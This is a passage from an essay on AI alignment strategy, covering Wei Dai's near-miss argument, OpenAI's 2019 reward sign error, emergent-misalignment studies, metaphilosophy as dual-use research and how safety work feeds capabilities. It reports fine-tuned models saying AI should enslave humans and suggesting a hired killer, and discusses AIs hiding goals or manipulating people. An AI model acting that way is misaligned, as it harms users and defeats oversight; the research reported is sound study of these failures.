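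The subject came up again in 2013, when Muehlhauser asked Dai whether he would prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it to one with 40. Dai said this was not clear, because an almost-friendly AI could be worse than an indifferent one. Muehlhauser agreed that this was possible. He thought the important questions were how much attempting friendly AI would raise the chance of such an AI, and what trade-off people would accept.

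One can write the trade-off as an inequality. Let a good future be worth 1, extinction 0, and the outcome of a near miss −k. If the attempt raises the chance of a good future by g and the chance of a near miss by e, it is worthwhile when

g > k × e.

If a near miss is ten times as bad as a good future is good, an attempt that adds one percentage point to the chance of success is worth making only if it adds less than a tenth of a point to the chance of a near miss. Dai thought g was tiny, so even a very small e could decide the matter. Neither of them offered a figure for e.

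Muehlhauser expected work towards friendly AI to reveal more about e than any other research could. He did not think even Yudkowsky would go ahead if the evidence showed a considerable chance of disaster. Dai replied that this was a very poor way to get the information, because the work might do harm in the meantime. He suggested instead studying how to limit the damage if people had to use a not-quite-friendly AI to prevent something worse.

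In a later exchange, one participant argued that misaligned AI would nearly always kill everyone, so if people survive, the AI is probably aligned. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of being aligned, and people survive in 1% of the misaligned cases. Then under 4% of the futures with survivors have a misaligned AI. His opponent thought that aligned AIs were a tiny target within a larger set of possible AIs that keep people alive but treat them badly. If the chance of alignment is instead 1%, and people survive in 5% of the misaligned cases, that share rises to about 83%. These figures are only illustrations, but the worry about near misses is most serious for people who, like Dai, think friendly AI is very hard.

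### The 2019 sign error

Researchers at OpenAI accidentally made a sign error of this kind. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how they trained a language model with 774 million adjustable numbers, small by today's standards, to write what people preferred. In one task, people compared possible continuations of a text, and the model got a higher reward for the kind they liked, such as cheerful ones. A second term in the reward kept its writing close to ordinary language.

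While tidying up the code, somebody introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the second term, so the model was trained to write natural language that would get the lowest ratings. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that letting any rater stop the training could have prevented it.

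The bug shows that competent people can reverse an AI's goal by mistake and leave its abilities intact, which is what the argument about sign errors requires. The instruction meant to prevent explicit text ended up specifying what the model produced, just as a theory of welfare would in Tomasik's example. But the researchers lost only one training run, because the model could only write text and they could correct the code. The case provides little evidence of how often a sign error would get past the checks on a much more important system.

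The same project also produced a near miss that did no such harm. The researchers wanted accurate summaries, but the raters preferred sentences copied from the original, so the model learned to copy. On one set of news articles, 98% of the sentences in its summaries were copies. Training on this slightly wrong goal still made the summaries much more accurate. When the researchers checked 60 of them, 55 passed, compared with 12 from the model before this training.

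### Emergent misalignment

A different kind of evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that training a model to do one narrow harmful thing can make it behave badly in general. In a longer account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also began to say that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hired killer to a user who was tired of her husband. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate was about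 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

The effect depended on the apparent purpose of the code. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class about security, training on the same code did not produce the effect. Training on secure code did not produce it either. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns the intention the examples seem to imply, as well as the task.

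This looks a little like a sign error, because a small change turns a helpful model into a harmful one that still writes fluently. Some researchers think the model has learned many characters from human writing and the training brings out a bad one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for such characters inside four models, using a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject or tone. Harmful training strengthened features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Turning up individual features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate nearly back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features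 and found many stories about villains and domination.

Other evidence counts against the idea of a single switch between good and evil. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Qirun Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could predict a model's bad behaviour before training it on harmful examples. They took 822 prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way and measured how far each was from the planned training examples in the model's internal activity before this training. After training, another AI model scored the answers for evil from 0 to 100. The scores tended to fall as distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) across 12 combinations of model and training data. Models without the harmful training showed almost no such pattern. Distance also did not matter when the researchers instructed a model to play an evil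 character, which suggests that harmful training does something different.

They also rewrote some of the training data without changing its content, turning conversation into computer code and insecure code into conversation. Both changes reduced misalignment, by about half on average. They then found the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model more misaligned.

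The correlation probably makes the effect look more predictable than it is for a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer that gave the best result. The AI judge's scores also agreed only moderately with a human's. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports Li and colleagues' general finding, as it also reports that misalignment was uneven across questions and partly predictable from the model's activity before the harmful training. Vetter and colleagues showed that turning up a feature by hand can cause broad misbehaviour, but this doesn't mean that ordinary training always works through that feature.

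None of these models is a near miss in Dai's sense. His argument was about an AI that consistently pursues goals that are nearly right because its builders tried to get them right. The misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues found came from training on deliberately harmful examples, and they describe it as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". Even after this training, most of GPT-4o's answers to their questions were not misaligned. An AI that maximised −V would behave well 80% of the time only if it was hiding its goal.

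One of their experiments bears on Muehlhauser's question. They used the same insecure code to train a base model, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained to be helpful or harmless. It also became misaligned, and at a higher rate than the version that had already been trained to be helpful and harmless. They could test this only by putting the questions inside a programming task, because the base model answered everything with code, and they don't know whether the difference holds for other models. But in this case, the misalignment did not depend on earlier training to make the model well behaved.

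Models that learn from human writing pick up detailed ideas of kindness and cruelty whether or not their developers care about either, and their scores on ethics tests tend to rise with their general ability. This knowledge does not make a model friendly, because an AI can know what people value without wanting it. But if future AI develops from such models, the chance of a near miss may be well above zero even when nobody attempts friendliness. The extra risk from attempting it, Muehlhauser's e, would then be smaller than the argument about design space implies. In 2013 it was natural to assume that an AI's goals would come anywhere near human concerns only if somebody had tried to make them do so, and therefore that almost all near misses would come from attempts at friendly AI.

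## Metaphilosophy as a safe topic

Philosophers have worked on ethics for more than two thousand years without settling it, and Dai doubted that they would finish before somebody built a superintelligent AI. Researchers could instead study metaphilosophy, meaning how people make progress on philosophical questions, so that an AI could continue the work correctly.

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai recalled that asking where probability theory came from led him to decision theory when he was about 25. Asking the same about decision theory led him to metaphilosophy about ten years later, because philosophers had produced decision theory by doing philosophy. He also said that, of all the AI topics he could work on, metaphilosophy seemed "least likely to cause harm", and that he had begun to think so as early as 2012. This claim is comparative, so it could be true even if metaphilosophy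 gives unfriendly AI some help.

### Three ways to deal with unfinished philosophy

Dai's *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013) considers an AI that takes charge of the whole future and tries to waste as little of that future's potential as possible. He thought this was much harder than stopping a particular AI from causing a disaster. The AI would need moral philosophy to know what is valuable, and moral philosophy depends on other subjects, such as the philosophy of mind. The AI would also need the right decision theory and the right theory of knowledge, or it might keep making the same mistakes forever. Dai saw three ways for the AI's builders to deal with these open problems.

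The AI's builders could solve the philosophical problems themselves and program the answers into the AI, which Dai called "Normative AI". He objected that human philosophers make slow progress and that the builders would have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI might meet until the end of the universe. They could foresee some, such as what to do about agents that can be copied, but they would not know what they had missed.

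A "Black-Box Metaphilosophical AI" would consult human minds without its builders understanding what those minds do when they philosophise. Its goal might be to do whatever a group of simulated philosophers would recommend after a thousand years of discussion. Dai thought this was risky because it is hard to test something you don't understand. In Christiano's version, the AI would also have to become extremely powerful before it could work out what the philosophers would say. By then nobody could test it safely, and it might cause a disaster before it had any philosophical competence.

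The builders of a "White-Box Metaphilosophical AI" would understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. Dai thought this might be the most promising approach. Few people had tried it, so there was no strong evidence that it was too hard for humans, but he saw no progress and no clear hint of how to begin.

One commenter defended the black box, arguing that an AI can protect the definition of its goal before it knows what the definition implies. If the goal refers to a program containing emulated philosophers, the AI can first remove outside dangers and then give them as long as they need. In response to Dai's point about testing, the commenter said that people could test the two parts separately. They could test the emulated philosophers while developing whole brain emulation, and test the AI on simpler programs that they fully understood. Dai replied that brain-inspired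 AI or crude emulations would probably arrive before good emulations, so a friendly AI that waited for good ones would come too late.

Even if the commenter's plan works, most of the research it needs is dual-use. Somebody first has to work out a general notion of a goal, which the commenter counted as decision theory, and figure out how to build an AI that pursues its goal at least as effectively as its rivals do. Both would help people build an AI with any goal. The philosophers' work is safe, but they do most of it after the race is over.

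### Whether small mistakes would correct themselves

Dai admitted in 2019 that people could never be sure they had removed every flaw from an AI's decision theory, and the same might seem true of its metaphilosophy. But he tentatively suggested that correct metaphilosophy might have a bigger "basin of attraction", meaning that more starting points would lead to it. An AI that starts with roughly the right way of doing philosophy can use it to find mistakes in its own approach, and the improved approach will help it find more.

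A simple example shows why the size of the basin matters. Let *e* be the AI's philosophical error, scaled so that the edge of the basin is at 1, and suppose that each round of reflection squares *e*. If the error starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.81 after one round and about 0.03 after five. If it starts at 1.1, it rises to 1.21 after one round and about 21 after five. Builders can therefore leave many mistakes for the AI to find if they are sure it starts inside the basin, but letting it reflect makes things worse if it starts outside.

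Dai thought humans clearly do not already use a decision theory inside the right basin. Yudkowsky's causal agent is an example of a reasoner outside it. The agent examines its own reasoning but keeps the flaw, so it builds successors that give in to the same stubborn rival. But Dai thought humans plausibly do have a way of doing philosophy inside the right basin. If so, an AI that learned it from them would not need a finished theory.

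There is some evidence that philosophers correct one another. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives the example of logical positivism. This is roughly the view that a statement is meaningless if nobody could test it by experience or prove it by logic. Serious philosophers once believed this, and philosophers today plausibly know that it is false. However, a change of mind is progress only if the new view is better, and nobody can check this by experiment.

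If careful people from different traditions kept moving apart as they reflected, they could not all be in the same basin, which would weaken the argument. Dai himself has since pointed out that philosophers disagree so much, even within one tradition, that much of human philosophy must be wrong, including many of its methods. People could disagree for a long time on the way to the same place, so this doesn't refute the idea of a basin, but it does make it harder to know whose method an AI should copy.

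There may also be no single correct method. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) considers how people decide whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no uniquely correct way to extend existing moral practice to this case, yet people may still care that an AI extends it in their way. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, therefore asks for "human-like" philosophy, meaning philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. If he is right about ethics, reflection could end in many different views, and human culture would have led people towards one of them. An intelligent AI could then reflect without making any mistake and settle on views that people would hate.

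An AI may not be in the basin even if humans are. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. A philosopher proposes new ideas and arguments, evaluates existing ones, and is changed by the experience in ways that affect how they later propose and evaluate. Machine learning might capture the evaluation, because people can rate arguments. But there are few examples of new ideas to learn from, and nobody can observe the changes in a philosopher's mind. If those changes are what correct people's mistakes, an AI that had learned only to rate arguments might look competent but be unable to recover from an error.

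One reader suggested building many different models of human philosophy and checking whether they agreed more as they improved. Close agreement would be some evidence of a basin. Dai replied that all the models might fail on a class of problems nobody had thought to test. He compared philosophy to a hypothetical computer that may revise its answer any number of times and succeeds if it eventually settles on the right one. Somebody watching the computer can never tell whether the current answer is the last. For the same reason, the basin argument offers some hope but no way to check that the AI has reached the right answers.

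### Whether metaphilosophy is a capability

Dai's own description of philosophy makes metaphilosophy look less safe than ethics. He described philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question, and suggested that it might be a "fully general purpose" way of solving problems. An algorithm for solving problems this way would be useful to an AI with any goal. It might also be most of what AI developers have been trying to build.

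In *Towards the operationalization of philosophy and wisdom* (2024), Thane Ruthenis tries to define philosophy formally. He describes its central skill as dividing a confusing subject into parts that people can study separately, as chemists did when they began to explain reactions in terms of atoms and molecules. Scientists need the same skill when they don't yet know what concepts to use, and he thinks company founders use it to create new kinds of business. He also suggests that such discoveries often depend on one or a few people, such as Claude Shannon, who founded information theory. If so, publishing a result in metaphilosophy could help unfriendly AI more than publishing an ordinary discovery would, because nobody else would soon have found it.

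A commenter on Dai's 2023 post thought that good philosophy ought to make people more effective, and that anyone who really solved metaphilosophy would be able to invent new forms of science very quickly and persuade billionaires to support them. He meant this as a test of whether somebody had succeeded, but it leads to a similar conclusion, that solving metaphilosophy would be extremely dual-use.

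AIXI's method of prediction, Solomonoff induction, is a precedent. It is a formal version of scientific reasoning that began as an answer to a philosophical question about how to learn from evidence, and it became part of a design for an intelligent agent. In the discussion of *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), a commenter cited it as the kind of formal account that science has and philosophy lacks, and said that a better understanding of mathematics and science makes it possible to improve AI at both. A successful theory of philosophy could also become part of an agent design, although it might prove as hard to put into practice as AIXI.

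Two objections to treating philosophy as a general method of solving problems do not remove the overlap. One of Dai's readers argued that philosophers are good at asking questions and separating out manageable pieces for scientists, but very bad at answering them. Finding the right question, however, is often the hardest part of research. Dai also called philosophy painfully slow, and a paper-clip AI with a fast way to design factories would have no reason to use a slow one. But Dai observed that people get around the slowness by using philosophy to find faster methods, as they did when they worked out how to do science.

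Whether metaphilosophy is safe therefore depends on which part someone works on. The following table is about an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips.

| Part of philosophical reasoning | Use to the paper-clip AI |
|---|---|
| Inventing concepts for a subject that nobody understands | Large, because it could lead to new sciences and technologies |
| Judging arguments about matters of fact | Large |
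| Noticing that an old concept doesn't fit a new situation | Large, partly because the AI has to decide what counts as a paper clip |
| Judging whether a goal is worth having | None, and it might threaten the AI's present goal |
| Extending ideas such as honesty in ways that people would accept | Small, except for deceiving people |

Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's capability to do human-like philosophy from its disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the capability by default, since a superintelligence would know how humans extend their ideas. The hard part, in his view, is getting the AI to use that knowledge when it decides what to do. A commenter on one of Dai's later posts similarly thought that powerful AIs would be able to explore philosophy "if only they had the motive".

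Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of why the disposition matters. Suppose an AI can foresee that people will approve a plan described one way and reject the same plan described another way. It can't find out which description is fair just by asking them, because it would also have to choose how to word that question. It has to understand manipulation well and care about avoiding it. An AI that didn't care could use the same understanding to choose whichever description works.

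In the model of the race, research on the capability has a positive *b*, although *b* may be small if developers would soon get the capability anyway. Research on the disposition seems safer, because learning how to make an AI care what people would endorse doesn't help anyone build an AI that doesn't care. But Carlsmith also says that producing the disposition is mostly a version of the general problem of getting an AI to do its best work on questions that are hard to check. Companies want to solve that problem for commercial reasons, and a good solution would make their systems more useful for all kinds of research.

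Dai's claim seems right for some of metaphilosophy but not for the white-box algorithm that he thought most promising. An algorithm that could invent new concepts and judge arguments would help an unfriendly AI if somebody left out the part about human values. He could still be right that the topic is less harmful than the alternatives, because nobody has come close to writing such an algorithm.

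### Whether AI labour changes what money can buy

Dai's complaint that one cannot throw resources at ethics and metaethics seemed to apply to metaphilosophy too. In 2013 he contrasted the philosophical problems of friendly AI with human cloning and embryo selection. He thought cloning and embryo selection could use large amounts of money because they consist of ordinary science and engineering, many people can work on them at once, and nobody has to get everything right the first time.

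Hardly anyone has worked on metaphilosophy, so the lack of progress doesn't show that funding wouldn't help. In 2023 Dai described the positions of four people he knew. One expected the first advanced AI to produce human uploads quickly and leave philosophy to them. Another had an unpublished idea for making AIs philosophically competent but was too busy to discuss it. A third thought about the subject in the background, and the fourth considered it important but was better suited to intent alignment.

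AI systems could do a great deal of philosophical work without waiting for more people to become interested. How much this helps depends on how philosophy makes progress. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* considers the Oxford philosopher's view that philosophy is one science among others and advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. On this view, if AI can automate the other sciences, it should be able to automate philosophy too, and many copies could work on separate problems at once. The essay still considers Dai more likely to be right. Dai finds it suspicious that the same AI methods would happen to work equally well for philosophy and the sciences, because people seem to make progress in philosophy by different means, which they understand much less well.

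Even if AIs can write philosophy in any quantity, somebody has to find the good parts. Suppose AIs produce 10,000 new arguments, of which 1% are sound and important, and judges accept 90% of the good arguments and 5% of the bad ones. The judges accept 90 good arguments and 495 bad ones, so about 85% of what they accept is bad. Ten times as many arguments would give them ten times as many good ones but leave this share unchanged. The share would rise if the AIs learned what persuades the judges. Once AIs make arguments easy to produce, the difficulty is in evaluating them, and spending more money helps only if it also improves evaluation.

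### AI systems as philosophers

In January 2024 Dai compared AI philosophy to the malformed hands that image generators were then producing. According to *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, both problems involve a shortage of good training data. But people can take more photographs of hands and see at once when a hand has six fingers, whereas they can't quickly produce more good philosophy or tell whether an AI's philosophy is good. Dai later added that AIs had become much better at drawing hands. The leading models at that time still couldn't count the fingers in an existing picture. When shown eight fingers, three models counted ten and one counted twelve.

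A commenter asked why models wouldn't learn philosophy from existing books and human ratings. He thought people would notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and would not give it power. Dai was uncertain, but he feared that technology would keep advancing faster than philosophy and that AIs trained to persuade would produce bad arguments that people couldn't resist.

Later in 2024, Cotton-Barratt announced a competition to attract more people to the subject, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. It offered $25,000 in prizes through AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI. He defined philosophy as trying to find answers by thinking when one can't observe them, and wisdom as thinking that avoids large-scale errors. A plan made of clever steps can still be unwise if its maker has forgotten its purpose. In the announcement, he raised the question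 of whether all this was just capabilities work and answered "Maybe!", but argued that two AIs of the same general ability could differ in wisdom. He wanted wisdom to keep up with cleverness, so his argument is about the ratio between them.

AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports that the competition drew 90 entries. Rudolf Laine won the largest prize, $7,000, for essays in which he argued that much of wisdom consists of habits people have built up from past experience, rather than solutions they search for on the spot. One judge, the philosopher David Manley, objected that following inherited habits can be very unwise, and that the wisest people often check whether a habit still makes sense. Ruthenis came second. The judges found his essay thought-provoking but warned readers to be critical, because he stated many of his claims without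 properly arguing for them.

Chris Leong, who won $4,000, compared ways to train a wise AI. A developer could have it imitate people the developer considers wise, which resembles Dai's black box, or work out the principles of wisdom and build the AI on them, which resembles the white box. Leong had originally argued for imitation, but one judge found his comparison more useful than that argument. The competition produced proposals and criticism but did not clearly establish which method was best. The expert judges had to decide which essays were good without any way to test the essays' conclusions, which is also a difficulty in the subject as a whole.

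Some philosophers now use AI in their ordinary work. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed how useful he finds ChatGPT for analytic philosophy. Clay and Ontiveros argue that AI tools could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did, and that philosophers have some obligation to help develop them. Others are less enthusiastic. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), Dan Kaufman observes that many colleagues sympathise with academics who use AI in their research but still feel they have to make excuses for it.

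None of this measures how good the AIs are. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models are better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students, though this is one person's impression. The Conceptual Reasoning Index is more systematic, and the rising scores on it suggest that models are getting better at predicting how an expert would rate an argument. But if the experts share a mistake, a model that makes the same mistake will score higher.

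Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to go beyond the experts. In one, philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the resulting AIs grade a better generation, and so on. This relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. But if the philosophers reward a persuasive kind of error, the first AIs will learn it and reward it in the next generation. Dai has doubted that human ratings remain reliable when a superhuman AI is trying to score well on them.

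The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. Developers would test them on questions with known or checkable answers in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, then ask the best performer the philosophical questions. This avoids asking philosophers to judge answers they can't understand. However, an AI could be excellent at forecasting and still start from the wrong moral intuitions. The plan is also dual-use, because its first stage is to build superintelligent AIs and find the way of reasoning that makes them best at science. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, but makes no claim about when.

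### Why automation may favour what people can score

Safety research with a measurable target looks much easier to automate. Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated all ten failures they targeted. When a failure is measurable, an AI researcher can repeatedly try a change, check whether the failure has become rarer, and keep or discard the change, without asking a person. It can't do the same with a theory of what makes a life go well, because no measurement shows that one theory has fewer moral errors than another.

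Carlsmith thinks philosophy is even harder to score than other questions that resist experiment. Nobody can immediately check a ten-year forecast, but developers can train an AI on shorter forecasts and see how they turn out. They can also test an argument that a new system is safe on less dangerous systems first. In ethics, people can observe which views become popular, but they can't learn from this which views are right.

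AI labour can hurt friendly AI even when it speeds up both the engineering of general AI and the necessary philosophy, if it speeds up the engineering more. Suppose that at the present pace the engineering would take 30 years and the philosophy 40, so the philosophy would be 10 years late. AI labour then makes the engineering ten times as fast and the philosophy twice as fast. The engineering now takes 3 years and the philosophy 20, so the philosophy is 17 years late. The philosophy would have to go slightly more than three times as fast as at the present pace for the delay to be shorter than the original 10 years.

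Carlsmith is less worried about this because he doesn't think people need to finish philosophy, or even know how to finish it, before they build advanced AI. An AI can know that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives without any sophisticated philosophy. He would first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use them to find better ways of evaluating philosophical work. This plan starts with problems where people can score the answers, and progress on those helps with the rest. He makes an exception for manipulation, because the AIs that do this research will already be able to manipulate the people they work with.

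Dai replied that AIs might become better than humans in most fields while remaining bad at philosophy, and that it could then be too late to stop. He later suggested that the AIs might still realise they were bad at philosophy, understand why this was dangerous and support a pause. But he expected them to lack such strategic judgement by default as well, although this lack might be somewhat easier to fix.

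### Steering AI towards wisdom

If automation doesn't favour philosophy by default, governments and funders could try to change that. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies the idea of differential progress to the abilities of AI systems. The main danger it identifies is AI that can automate AI research, because this could turn a controllable system into a superintelligence very quickly. It proposes giving an international project a monopoly on training runs that are both above a certain size and aimed at automating AI research, chip design or other potentially catastrophic technology. Companies could continue to build other kinds of advanced AI.

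Governments would also pay for what Forethought calls "artificial wisdom", meaning abilities that help people deal with the change. These include forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation, finding agreements that benefit everyone, and teaching decision-makers quickly. Governments could offer grants and prizes, build such systems themselves, or make advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. Forethought argues that it can even be good for a rival country to have some of these abilities, since an AI that finds mutually beneficial treaties helps both sides.

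The proposal depends on separating helpful abilities from dangerous ones. Forethought acknowledges that somebody might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited things, and a reader asked how regulators could draw a clear line around AI that automates AI research. Philosophy makes this line harder to draw because an AI that can invent concepts for ethics may also be able to invent them for machine learning, where the results are easier to test and worth much more money.

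Paying for wisdom may also reproduce the bias towards what people can score. Forethought suggests that a government could use technical benchmarks to decide when a company has earned its payment. This is practical for forecasting, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events, but there is no comparable test for ethical deliberation. A company that wanted the money would therefore have reason to work on forecasting. To avoid this, funders would have to pay experts to judge the work and accept that the experts will sometimes be wrong.

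Carlsmith's suggestions are closer to the problem of philosophy itself. He would collect examples of people reasoning well when a real decision forces them to extend an idea, because he thinks these would be more useful than most academic papers. He would also let AIs reflect on their own ethical views in a contained setting and study where they end up. This could provide evidence about Dai's basin of attraction. If models that started with slightly different views became more alike, and people who examined their reasoning continued to approve of it, the basin would look larger. If the models moved apart, developers would learn that they had to get the starting point much closer to right.

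## How work on safe problems leads to unsafe ones

Research on what people value may never help anyone build an unfriendly AI, but the researchers who do it may move on to work that would. Dai raised this worry in 2012, when he and Muehlhauser were discussing whether people could work on the safer parts of friendly AI in public. The institute was already encouraging public work by supporting research associates who were free to publish, and it had released a list of open problems.

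### Momentum and linked problems

Dai thought people could not easily tell in advance whether a problem was safe, or stop once the research had gained momentum. He gave himself as an example. He had become concerned that decision theory was dangerous, but said he was "having trouble getting even myself to stop". He did mostly stop around that time, but he had thought of the danger himself, and a researcher who heard about it from somebody else would presumably find it easier to ignore.

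He also thought the problems were connected, so people working on a problem that seemed safe would grow curious about a related unsafe one. It would be very hard to make all of them careful enough never to leak a dangerous result or publish it for their academic reputation. The institute might choose unusually careful people at first, but their papers would attract others it had not chosen.

Adding researchers would make a leak more likely even if the newcomers were as careful as the founders. If each researcher has a 2% chance of publishing something dangerous in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 18% with ten researchers and about 87% with a hundred.

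In the model of the race, even a result in ethics can do harm if it leads to other work. In the level race, a unit of work saves the friendly side 0.05 years and the unfriendly side 0.1 years, so a safe result worth one unit to friendly AI improves the lead by 0.05 years. Suppose it might lead to a further result worth one unit to friendly AI and four to unfriendly AI, which would worsen the lead by 0.35 years. If the chance of that is more than one in seven, the safe result does harm on average.

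Muehlhauser said that he, Yudkowsky and many others agreed with both of Dai's points, but that open research had benefits as well as drawbacks. Dai wondered why nobody had mentioned the problem when they were deciding whether to publish papers on updateless decision theory. He admitted he had thought of it in this general form only the day before.

Nesov recalled estimating a 95% chance that nobody would ever solve friendly AI if people researched it before whole brain emulation, and 97% if they didn't. He thought they could encourage the research for now and decide later when to stop, because there was almost no theory yet. Dai answered that they would have to stop well before anyone tried to build a friendly AI, because of the slippery slope. The right time to stop would depend largely on how many people had joined the field and how much influence the institute had over them. If the field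 became popular, stopping would be harder, because more people would be working in it and they would pay less attention to its founders.

### From humanity's wishes to logical uncertainty

Dai's example of linked problems began with coherent extrapolated volition, a goal for friendly AI that Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on those wishes that people shared.

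To extrapolate a person's wishes, the AI has to know which parts of the person's mind are wishes. A man who smokes every day and keeps trying to give up seems to want two opposite things, and the AI would need a rule for deciding which to extrapolate. Anyone who intends to write coherent extrapolated volition as a program therefore has to define preference formally. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what people would want on reflection without such a definition. A builder who emulated a group of people and asked them what to do could leave them to decide what a preference is, as in Dai's black-box approach.

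Work on preferences leads next to decision theory, because an observer can't infer what someone wants from what they do without assuming something about how they decide. Suppose a woman facing Newcomb's problem takes only the opaque box and leaves the $1,000 behind. If she reasons causally, she must not have wanted the $1,000, but if she reasons evidentially, she probably wanted as much money as she could get.

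So this step is partly unavoidable. But it requires a description of how humans decide, including their mistakes, and psychologists can supply some of that. Updateless decision theory is about how an ideal program should decide. Researchers are tempted to move from studying human decisions to studying ideal ones because ideal agents are easier to describe mathematically, and because a friendly AI will also need some way of making decisions. Nesov's further reason was that he could not rule out a definition of human preferences simple enough to use before emulation arrived, and he saw decision theory as a way to find out whether one existed. If the idea turned out to be naive, that would at least be an argument to put to powerful people in the race to emulation.

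Decision theory leads in turn to logical uncertainty, because an agent that reasons about its own code has to guess the results of calculations it can't finish. A working AI would need a way to do this, but a theorist can assume one, as Dai's 2009 theory did with a subroutine that supplied the probabilities. Somebody interested only in the nature of preference could go on assuming one. But the missing subroutine is also an attractive mathematical puzzle, and the institute's researchers went on to work on it and developed logical induction.

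Anyone building a complete friendly AI from explicit theory therefore has to take every step in Dai's chain, while someone who only wants to understand human values could stop early. Dai considered logical uncertainty, which comes at the end of the chain, more dual-use than decision theory, so the end is also the most dangerous part.

But people can also move from dangerous problems to safer ones, as Dai did when he moved from decision theory to metaphilosophy. Links between problems will draw more people towards dangerous work than away from it only if the dangerous problems are more appealing, for example because they offer quicker progress or more academic credit. Mathematics probably offers more of both than metaethics. Muehlhauser gave academic "traction" as one reason for the institute to concentrate on mathematical research.

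### Recruitment

In 2013 Muehlhauser told Dai that it looked really useful to gather very talented young people and interest them in friendly AI theory, strategy for reducing the risk, and effective altruism (trying to do as much good as possible with one's time and money). Dai agreed about strategy and effective altruism but pointed out that the institute's workshops were all about the theory.

Dai expected some people who came for the theory to end up working on capability. They might become fascinated by a problem and keep working on it after it turned out to help AI in general. Or they might find that they couldn't solve their problem without first making AI more capable, and switch to doing that. Their papers would then draw in people who enjoyed the technical problems and had no interest in safety. Dai compared this to a snowball. He asked how the institute would get everyone to stop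 if it later decided that trying to build friendly AI was too dangerous, or saw that it had caused a lot of unwanted capability work. Muehlhauser said he understood, and passed on Yudkowsky's suggestion that the three of them talk about it when Dai came to town a few days later.

Muehlhauser had already given two replies to Dai's broader criticism. He thought a non-profit had only a slim chance of building friendly AI before the rest of the world built general AI, or even of speeding up general AI by a meaningful amount.

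He also expected the institute to learn things from technical work that it could not learn by thinking about strategy alone, such as how hard friendly AI was, how much of it other organisations could do, and which problems contained hidden dangers and might have to stay secret. He compared this to nanotechnology. People who worked through the physical details realised that tiny machines that would copy themselves until they had consumed everything were probably easier to avoid than some other dangers, although they had seemed the greatest risk from a distance.

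When Dai asked what the institute had learned so far, Muehlhauser said "very little", because it hadn't been doing the work for long. Dai thought doing the work was an inefficient way to get this information. Momentum is also a concern, because the institute would find out that a problem was dangerous only after people had started working on it.

The reply about non-profits is plausible for the institute's own research, but a small organisation that does little research can still influence what many other people do. For example, when Muehlhauser asked new donors and workshop participants how they had found the institute, their most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky was publishing free online. Yudkowsky could attract people this way without producing any technical results.

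### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Ngo (2026) argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities at three leading AI companies. He worked at two of them, DeepMind and OpenAI, and saw some of this himself, but his judgements about other people's motives are partly guesswork.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had been an early participant on LessWrong and given talks about the risk from general AI. *Book Review*, a blog essay on Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes how Legg took his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, who, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, also funded the conference. Business Insider, citing the *New York Times*, reports that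 Hassabis got Thiel interested at a party by talking about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight in chess, and that Thiel invested about $2.25 million.

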